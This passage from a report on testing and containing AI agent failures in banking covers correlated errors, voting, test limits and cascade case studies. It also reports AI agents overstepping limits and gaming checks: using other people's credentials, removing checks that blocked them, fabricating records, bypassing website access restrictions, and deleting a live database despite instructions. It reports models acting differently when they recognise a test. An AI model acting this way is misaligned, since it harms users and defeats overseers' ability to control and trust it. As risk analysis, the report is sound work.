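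The results also vary widely by task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 other tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.12, while the other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another. A bank therefore cannot choose two vendors from published figures and assume that their models will make different mistakes on its invoices. It has to run both models on the same cases and count the shared errors.

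Tieman and Markou offer a first screening that takes less work. They estimated how many patterns two models' answers shared by measuring how well a compression program could shrink them together, after correcting for how often each character appeared. Shared failure was about half as strong among the pairs with the fewest patterns in common as among those with the most. It showed no such drop among pairs whose answers differed more in meaning. This is only a correlation, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Making models work in different formats has also had modest effects. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes models that translate requirements into formal logic. When two translations were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they used the same language and 22% if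 they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the share fell from 10% to 6%.

### Thirteen votes on every step

Some developers still build systems that assume errors are independent. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose splitting a task into small steps, running each step on several models and taking the majority answer. Their system starts with five runs and goes up to thirteen if the vote is close. If each run is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of five runs is wrong 0.12% of the time, and a majority vote of thirteen is wrong about once in a million. The researchers, who work for the AI company Lyzr, report 3.4 errors per million steps in three business uses.

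They justify independence by running the models with different random seeds and sampling settings. But they also report an error correlation of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 when they vary the sampling, and 0.08 between model families. Their own upper limit for correlated errors has the same form as the beta-factor model:

(1 − ρ) × P + ρp

Here P is the error rate of the vote under independence and ρ is the correlation. With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, the limit is about 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower. If the correlation arises because some steps are harder for every model, and the difficulty follows a beta distribution, the majority of thirteen runs is wrong about 1,900 times per million. Both figures are hundreds of times the target.

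By this formula, the correlation must be below about 0.00005 to guarantee 3.4 errors per million. Patel and colleagues put the tolerable correlation at 0.99, apparently because they calculated the share of failures that must be independent and mistook it for the share that may be common. They also used only three models, so thirteen runs must include several runs of the same model, and the average correlation is probably above 0.08.

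They also argue that agents that err will usually give different wrong answers, so no wrong answer will win a majority. That may be true when the agents read an amount from an invoice, but not when the agents must choose between releasing and holding a payment, because then there is only one wrong answer.

Voting could still be useful to a bank. Even 4,000 errors per million is less than a tenth of the original 50,000, and a split vote is a good reason to bring in a person. But as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, a vote cannot correct an error that every agent makes.

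### AI systems that check other AI systems

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another, because the checker tends to approve mistakes it would have made. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One grader from the Qwen family gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate when the same questions were multiple-choice. All nine graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

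A bank would run into this if it used a language model to grade the release agent's investigations. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss 2% of forged invoices, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, like those of the three leading judges. The chance that the checker also misses a forgery that the agent has missed is

p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.56 × 0.98 ≈ 57%

The checker catches 98% of all forgeries but only 43% of those that get past the agent. About 114 in 10,000 forgeries get past both, compared with 4 if their errors were independent. A validator should therefore measure what share of the agent's mistakes the checker catches.

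Using a checker from another model family may not reduce shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test in which an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared at least as many errors with a Qwen judge as other Qwen models did. Pairing a model that tended not to commit to a verdict with a more decisive one worked better, but this observation comes from only six combinations.

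Banks may also use agents to validate their conventional models. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes crediting such an agent only with faults that the bank's fixed tests missed. The paper tests this scoring on scripted stand-ins, not real agents. One stand-in repeated what the fixed tests had reported, and another accepted whatever the model's developers claimed. Each found three of five planted faults by the usual count, but neither found the two that the fixed tests had missed. Conventional programs can also share faults. In an early version of the exercise, the program under test reused code from the program that supplied the correct answers, so a fault in that code could go unnoticed.

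### When one well-tested model is better

A bank that uses several models must divide its validation effort among them, and the weaker models can make the combined result worse than the best model's alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that several common measures of diversity partly reflect accuracy, so a group can look diverse merely because it contains weak models.

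The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment also supports this case. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million tests, so anyone able to run those tests could have chosen one of them. Choosing a program this way requires a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which a bank has for some of an agent's decisions but not all.

The better choice depends on whether the harm grows in proportion to the number of failures or becomes much worse past some point. Suppose the payments bank can use one well-tested model, which develops a fault on 0.1% of days, or split its payments among five less-tested models, each of which develops a fault on 0.3% of days. A fault puts half of that model's payments on hold. The bank runs short of cash if more than 2,000 payments, worth $40 million, are on hold.

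| | One well-tested model | Five less-tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Days with at least one fault | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Payments held by one fault | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Average payments held per day | 5 | 15 |
| Days with a cash shortage, if faults are independent | 0.1% | Less than 0.0001% |

The five models delay three times as many payments as the single model but almost never cause a shortage. This advantage shrinks if some faults strike all five at once, and when these common-cause faults exceed a third of all faults, the five models cause more shortages than the single one. Several of the correlations between leading models are higher than a third, but they come from exam questions, forecasts and judgments. Faulty updates may be much less correlated, because different vendors seldom update on the same day. Using several models may therefore protect the bank well against a bad update but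 poorly against a cleverly forged invoice.

If every bank chooses the best-tested model, many will choose the same one, which may be worse for the banks as a group even if it is best for each. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, where 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of that gap is legitimate because some applicants suit none of the jobs, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is also less likely to find a firm that disagrees.

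Financial firms were at risk of failing together before they used language models. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes August 2007, when one or more large quantitative funds had to sell shares quickly. The falling prices caused losses at other funds that held similar portfolios but had no formal connection to the sellers.

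## Can testing find rare and unfamiliar failures?

A fault that affects many agents at once may appear only once in several years, so a bank that wants to find it before it does harm has to rely on tests. If a test finds no fault, the strength of that evidence depends first on the number of trials.

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of cases and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be at least 3, so

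n ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 10,000 payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | More than 800 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p test cases if none fail, and about 4.7/p if one fails. If the release agent handles 500 past cases correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Running each case five times reveals inconsistent behaviour, but the test still covers only 500 cases.

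These figures understate how hard it is to rule out shared faults, because payments affected by the same fault are not independent trials. On the morning of the vendor's update, one fault held up half of the day's payments, so the whole day counts as a single trial for faults of that kind. To show that such faults occur on fewer than one day in 1,000, the bank would need 3,000 working days without one, or about twelve years.

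### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aircraft engineers reached this limit decades ago. For failures that could bring down an airliner, they commonly aim for less than one per billion flight hours. To show this, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is 34 years on 10,000 computers running day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot avoid the need for such long tests. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that programmers find and fix during testing, also need far too much testing.

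Combining separately written programs doesn't solve the problem either. If two programs each fail once in 32,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in a billion runs. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot establish independence at this level. A tester would need about three billion runs of the pair, as many as for a single program with the same target failure rate.

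In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate, and the system then runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it survives a further time s is

t / (t + s)

After 30 clean days, the release agent would have an even chance of getting through the next 30 without a failure and an 11% chance of getting through the next 250. A validator with other reasons to trust the agent, such as a simple design, can be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that such reasons help, but not enough for the most demanding reliability targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

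Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organization RAND, did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American traffic causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because it requires nearly a hundred deaths. A bank that wants to estimate an agent's failure rate, rather than just show that it is below some limit, would also need to observe many failures.

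Most banks can accept a much higher failure rate than an airline can. If one wrongly released payment in a million is tolerable, a bank that handles 10,000 payments a day could collect the evidence that it meets that rate in 300 days, as long as nothing changed in the meantime.

### Why old evidence loses value

The 3/p rule assumes a single, fixed failure rate. If the vendor updates its agent every 30 days, each version handles only 300,000 payments, so even a record with no failures can't show that a version's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

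Suppose a bank has shown that the old version fails less than once in a million payments. Suppose also that one update in 50 introduces a fault affecting 1% of payments. The expected failure rate after an update is then 0.02 × 1%, or 200 per million. The long clean record hardly affects this figure, which depends almost entirely on how often updates go wrong. 300 clean trials are enough to rule out a fault that large, so a standard set of automated tests can catch the worst updates quickly. But a fault that affects one payment in 100,000 could stay hidden until the next version.

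A new tool creates a different gap. If the bank lets the release agent change a payee's account details, none of its earlier trials will include that action, however many there were. A new neighbouring agent can also invalidate old results by sending different inputs, even if the agent under test hasn't changed. The vendor's update invalidated the release agent's earlier results in this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

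### Testing where failures are likely

Most random trials test easy cases. With importance sampling, testers run difficult cases more often than they occur in real use, then weight the failures to correct for this. If a case x makes up a share f(x) of real work and a share g(x) of the test, a failure on it counts as f(x)/g(x) failures. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trials.

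For example, suppose 0.1% of investigations involve forged invoices and the agent wrongly releases 1% of those. That is one failure in 100,000 investigations, so a random test would need about a million investigations to produce ten failures. A tester could instead run 2,000 investigations, half of them with forged invoices, and also expect about ten. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.002/2,000, which is still one in 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as the random test's but needs only one five-hundredth as many investigations.

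The weights depend on facts that testers cannot check from the test itself. If forgeries really make up 0.5% of investigations, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The testers' forgeries must also be as good as the criminals'. A single failure on an ordinary invoice would raise the estimate from 10 per million to about 1,000, because its weight would be about 2, a thousand times that of a failure on a forgery. Importance sampling works well when testers already know roughly which kinds of cases are likely to fail.

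Adaptive stress testing leaves more of that search to an algorithm. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. An ordinary simulator draws events such as the pilots' manoeuvres at random at each step. In this study, the algorithm controlled those draws and looked for the most likely sequence that ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

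The algorithm scored each simulated flight by adding up the logarithms of its events' probabilities. It added a bonus for a near-collision and otherwise subtracted a penalty that grew with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The penalty allowed the algorithm to improve before it had found any near-collisions. It was considerably better than random simulation at finding near-collisions, and also at finding likely ones.

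A bank could use the same method to look for cash shortages. Suppose a faulty update occurs on one day in 500 and causes a shortage by itself. A mistyped threshold occurs on one day in 2,000 and causes a shortage only if the team is badly understaffed, which happens on one day in 20. On a given day, the probability of a shortage is 1 in 500 through the update and 1 in 40,000 through the threshold, so a good search would find the faulty update first. Lee and colleagues later developed a version that looks for cases in which one system fails and another doesn't. A bank could use it to compare an agent before and after an update.

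The search finds likely paths to failure but does not estimate the overall probability of failure. If it finds none, it may have stopped too early. It needs a simulator that can repeat a run exactly, which may be impossible when a vendor runs the model. Above all, the simulator must include whatever causes the failure, such as customers who resend held payments. If the simulator understates how often staff are absent, the search will rank the paths in the wrong order.

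OpenAI uses a looser kind of search on language models, giving auditor agents a lot of computing power to invent situations, observe how a model responds, and adapt their next attempt. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Nobody had to list these failures beforehand, so the method is a promising way to find unfamiliar ones. It provides little evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary work, because nobody knows how common the invented situations are.

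### How well a simulation predicts real use

Researchers can compare a simulation's forecasts with what happens after launch, much as in a back-test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and compared those rates with the rates in real use after the model's release.

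Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of scoring well in training without doing what the developers intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

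For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They were usually better for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, which is when a bank would most need a warning. The method can also reveal new problems. Williams and colleagues found that it would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

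But the method has limits that matter for payments. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 3 in 100,000 replies. They also simulated one reply at a time, so users could not react to it, just as customers cannot react when recorded payments are replayed.

### Agents that recognize a test

There is now some evidence on Nagaraj and Lee's warning that an agent may detect a test and behave differently. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such results as part of a wider trend in which several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the test results were wrong,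 because a model can consider whether it is being tested without acting differently.

Other experiments do show differences in behaviour, but in both directions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Hsu and Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings while they write software. The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real work. In 57% to 84% of test runs, they mentioned in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them, compared with 5% to 24% of runs in real use.

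The reason seems to be that many of the models misjudged what the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it did so 23% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real cases. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so a bank could still use such a test to choose between agents.

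A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The results come from a single task and the author calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a bank can't assume two versions of a model will react to a test in the same way.

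Developers also have some evidence from inside the models. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a validator cannot correct the test results for this effect.

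A cautious validator could discard every run in which the agent considered that it might be in a test. If the agent did so in 96% of three million clean runs, 120,000 would remain, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 40,000 but not 1 in a million. Even that bound may be too optimistic, because an agent can recognize a test without writing that down, and the remaining runs may be unusual in other ways.

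More realistic tests are a better remedy. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations in which models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use. Realism is harder to achieve for agents, because the test must also simulate their tools' responses. OpenAI uses a second language model to imitate those responses, but an inconsistency can reveal that the environment is artificial. For example, the release agent might see an account balance that stays the same after a payment has gone out.

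Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even if the agent seems to have thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an AISI test in which the model had tried to attack people outside the exercise. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A validator who dismissed a forged payment because the agent "knew it was only a test" could be making a serious mistake.

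### Tests that reach real systems

Connecting a test to real systems makes it more realistic, but can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The models submitted forms and bypassed access restrictions, and some of the sites belonged to government agencies, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In most cases, a model that could not finish its task worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

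Anthropic considers the practical effects minimal. But ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the company has cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. In one case, the company took more than two months to discover what a model had sent, so even a developer looking for unusual behaviour did not at first notice everything its models did during tests.

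*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that, in an earlier review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found three such incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left one open. If the six runs were spread randomly, someone who examined 10,000 runs would have had a 65% chance of finding none of them. The one-in-23,500 figure isn't a failure rate for Claude, since the runs involved different tasks and only some had a working connection.

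These incidents give a bank good reason to test the sandbox before it tests the agent. If somebody leaves live payment credentials in the sandbox, the release agent could send real money while every record labels the run a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that a bank could copy. A program detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A tightly sealed sandbox is safer but less realistic, so an agent may more easily recognize it as a test.

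### What a bank may conclude from a passed test

After n trials without a failure, a bank can reasonably infer that the agent fails in fewer than about 3/n of cases like those tested, as long as its version, its tools and the systems it interacts with stay the same. This estimate applies to real cases only if they resemble the test cases, which the bank can check in a pilot.

Whether 3/n is low enough depends on what a failure can cost. If a failure loses an amount A and the bank will accept an expected loss of c per investigation, it needs

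n ≈ 3A/c

If an investigation costs $20, a $20,000 payment requires 3,000 clean trials and a $250,000 payment requires 37,500. If the agent can release a hundred $20,000 payments with one action, it requires 300,000. A bank that can run only 3,000 trials could therefore start by capping the total the agent can release at once at $20,000, then raise the cap as the evidence grows. The calculation covers only failures that the test could have produced.

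## Can a cascade be stopped once it has started?

Some failures will get past any test a bank can afford, so it also matters how quickly the bank can stop one. If a failure causes losses at a steady rate r, the loss before it stops is roughly

r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a faulty update pushes the vendor's fraud scores down, and the payment-release agent sends thieves $2 million an hour. If an alarm goes off after 10 minutes, a manager takes 20 minutes to decide to switch the agent off, and the shutdown takes another 5, the bank loses about $1.2 million. An alarm twice as fast would save about $170,000, while letting the clerk who sees the alarm switch off the agent without asking anyone would save nearly $670,000.

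Delay costs more in a cascade, because the losses speed up. If they start at r₀ per minute and the rate doubles every τ minutes, the loss after T minutes is

r₀τ(2^(T/τ) − 1) / ln 2

If losses start at $10,000 a minute and the rate doubles every five minutes, they total about $500,000 after 15 minutes and $4.5 million after 30, so a bank that takes 30 minutes to react instead of 15 loses nine times as much. If the first action does all the damage, as in Nagaraj and Lee's irreversible events, even an instant reaction can't reduce it.

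### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and securities markets. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

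Such a rule can amplify its own selling, because the program's sales raise the volume. If buyers resell each contract m times within the minute, every contract traded in one minute leads to 0.09 × (1 + m) trades in the next. This branching number reaches 1 when m is about 10. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, can resell a contract many times in a minute when they trade mostly with one another.

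*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines E-mini trades on the day of the crash and the three days before. The high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change as prices fell, so a check for unusual behaviour among them would probably have found nothing. Together with other short-term middlemen, they never held more than 6,000 contracts overall, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

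By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software detects chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. If the next trades in a chain would move the price by more than 6 index points, about half a percent, the exchange stops executing trades. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction.

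Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to where they had started. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in the share markets. It had an interest in praising its own software, but the timing supports the view that the pause helped. The seller's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the seller hadn't run out of contracts when prices began to recover. But this was a single event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause to see whether prices would have recovered anyway.

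One exchange had ended a cascade by stopping everybody at once, but the shares themselves fared worse. They trade on many exchanges, and no common pause covered them. The CFTC and SEC found that many firms' trading programs instead stopped by themselves when prices moved beyond preset limits. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers and made the cascade worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

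### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had no automatic stop on the system that failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function. On the eighth server, the flag still activated that function, which no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

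A fault in Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had plenty of opportunity to detect the fault. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing. Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and doing it. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly,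 and those servers then started making the same mistake.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders much sooner, after about a second.

A staged release protects a bank only if each stage runs the operations that could fail. Knight had installed its new code in stages, on a few servers a day, but the orders that used the flag began to arrive only on 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault.

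### Controls on automated trading

Securities firms and exchanges now use several kinds of control against such errors. Knight's case shows what each of them can and can't do:

| Control | What it does | Its relevance at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects orders beyond a set price, size or total exposure | Knight had some limits, but no firm-wide limit that could block the orders |
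| Output check | Compares the orders a system sends with those it received | Knight had no such check on the faulty system |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect |
| Trading pause | Stops trading in a share after a large price move | The SEC reports moves above 10% in only 37 of the 154 shares |
| Conformance test | Checks software against an exchange's systems before use | The fault lay in old code on a server that staff had missed |

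The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be errors or duplicates. Brokers must also review their controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them. The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, are more specific. Firms must be able to cancel all their open orders at once, test whether their software works with each exchange, and get an alert within five seconds of a problem. They must also test their systems at twice the busiest message volume of the previous six months.

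Such a rule does not guarantee that firms have the controls. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the American rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not asked what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) made Knight its first enforcement case under the rule, and the firm paid $12 million to settle. The case is good evidence of what missing controls can cost, but offers little evidence of how well controls work in firms that have them.

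Trading pauses have a mixed record. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges proposed to pause trading in certain shares if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes, as Compliance Week reported. A newer version of this control halted trading nearly 1,300 times during the turmoil on the morning of 24 August 2015. The halts made it harder to price funds that held the affected shares. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Prices hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and some investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. A bank should expect people to react to its shut-offs in the same way, for example by sending payments early if they know a hold is likely.

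In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024), then acting head of the OCC, compares the adoption of AI with the history of electronic trading. Computers first gave traders information, then helped them trade faster, and finally traded by themselves under programmed instructions. He sees AI on the same path and argues that the danger rises steeply at each step. He would have banks decide in advance on gates between the steps, because few firms will slow down voluntarily once competitors are moving ahead. Banks would pass each gate only when the controls are in place and someone is clearly accountable.

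The comparison supports his advice, since regulators wrote many of the trading controls only after accidents. But trading is easier to control than most of what agents do. Software can check an order's price and quantity almost instantly, and an exchange can halt all trading in a contract at once. Software can check the release agent's payments in much the same way, but not its letters to customers, and there is no equivalent of an exchange that can pause all the agents that might affect one another.

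### When the first fault is gone but the failure continues

Three recent outages show how misleading it can be to measure only the time until engineers stop a fault. The security company CrowdStrike, Amazon's cloud service AWS, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, each removed or reversed the original fault within a few hours:

| Outage | Time to remove the fault | Time until service was largely back to normal |
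|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 1 hour 18 minutes | About 10 days |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |

CrowdStrike's customers had a common-cause failure when the company sent a faulty update to its security software and Windows computers crashed on loading it. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, and Microsoft put the number of affected computers at about 8.5 million, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download a repair, so someone had to fix them by hand.

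The update relied on a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so they never tried to read it. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new software versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither safeguard applied to this kind of update. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates too. If the first stage had reached 1% of the affected computers and the company had then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. In the timing formula, stages mainly reduce the rate of loss, which helps when nobody can react quickly enough.

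The AWS outage was much more of a cascade. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to software that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of this software. One copy fell behind and overwrote the current addresses with an old list, just as another was deleting old lists. That left DynamoDB with no address, and the software could not repair the damage. Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

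While the DynamoDB database was down, many physical servers lost their registration with the system that starts new virtual machines, because that system needed DynamoDB to keep in touch with them. When the database came back, these servers all had to register again. The queue grew so long that attempts expired before the system could finish them, which created still more attempts. For example, if a system handles 1,000 requests a minute and each expires after ten minutes, a request that joins a queue of 50,000 would have to wait 50 minutes, so it expires before its turn. Engineers had no procedure for this, but they eventually limited new work and restarted machines to clear the queues.

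The payments bank could have the same problem, since its staff would need nearly 17 hours to clear 5,000 held payments. If customers resend a payment after waiting three hours, the queue fills with duplicates while staff are still working through the originals. The bank would need to block the duplicates before starting on the backlog.

Much of the delay in stopping the Cloudflare outage came from engineers misreading the problem. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file went out to the whole network and exceeded a limit of 200 entries, which crashed the software that handles web traffic, according to Converge Digest. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of these files were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This led engineers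 to suspect an attack. Cloudflare plans to add more kill switches and to stop its own error reports from overloading the network during a failure.

### Safeguards that shut down healthy parts

Nearly six hours into the AWS outage, one of the company's own safeguards began to cause problems. Automatic health checks test the machines that distribute incoming traffic and remove any that seem faulty. New machines were coming into service before their network settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed the checks. The extra work slowed the checks down, and the safeguard started to remove large amounts of working capacity. Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but to stop this part of the cascade they had to switch off the automatic removal. They did so at 9:36, which ended most of the connection errors. AWS is now limiting how much capacity the safeguard can remove at once.

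Power grids have a similar problem. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software at an Ohio utility failed at 2:14 p.m. without anyone noticing, and between 3:05 and 3:41 three major lines sagged into trees and shut down. The joint American and Canadian investigation found that even then, cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout. Shortly before 4:06, a fourth line shut down under the extra load. Over the next seven minutes or so, protective equipment disconnected lines and generators across the region. Many of these lines and generators had no fault, but each disconnection pushed more load onto those still running.

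The operators therefore had about an hour to stop the cascade before its final few minutes, when nobody could have stopped it. They would have needed working alarms and the willingness to black out some customers deliberately while most of the grid still looked normal. The failure at the payments bank also began slowly, with held payments building up all day before the liquidity agent lent the money. A rule that blocked overnight lending once held payments passed a certain total would have taken effect during that time, without anyone needing to work out what was wrong.

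### Detecting a cascade among agents

Public reports of accidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe one agent damaging one system, and few, if any, document an error passing through a chain of agents. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to change nothing.

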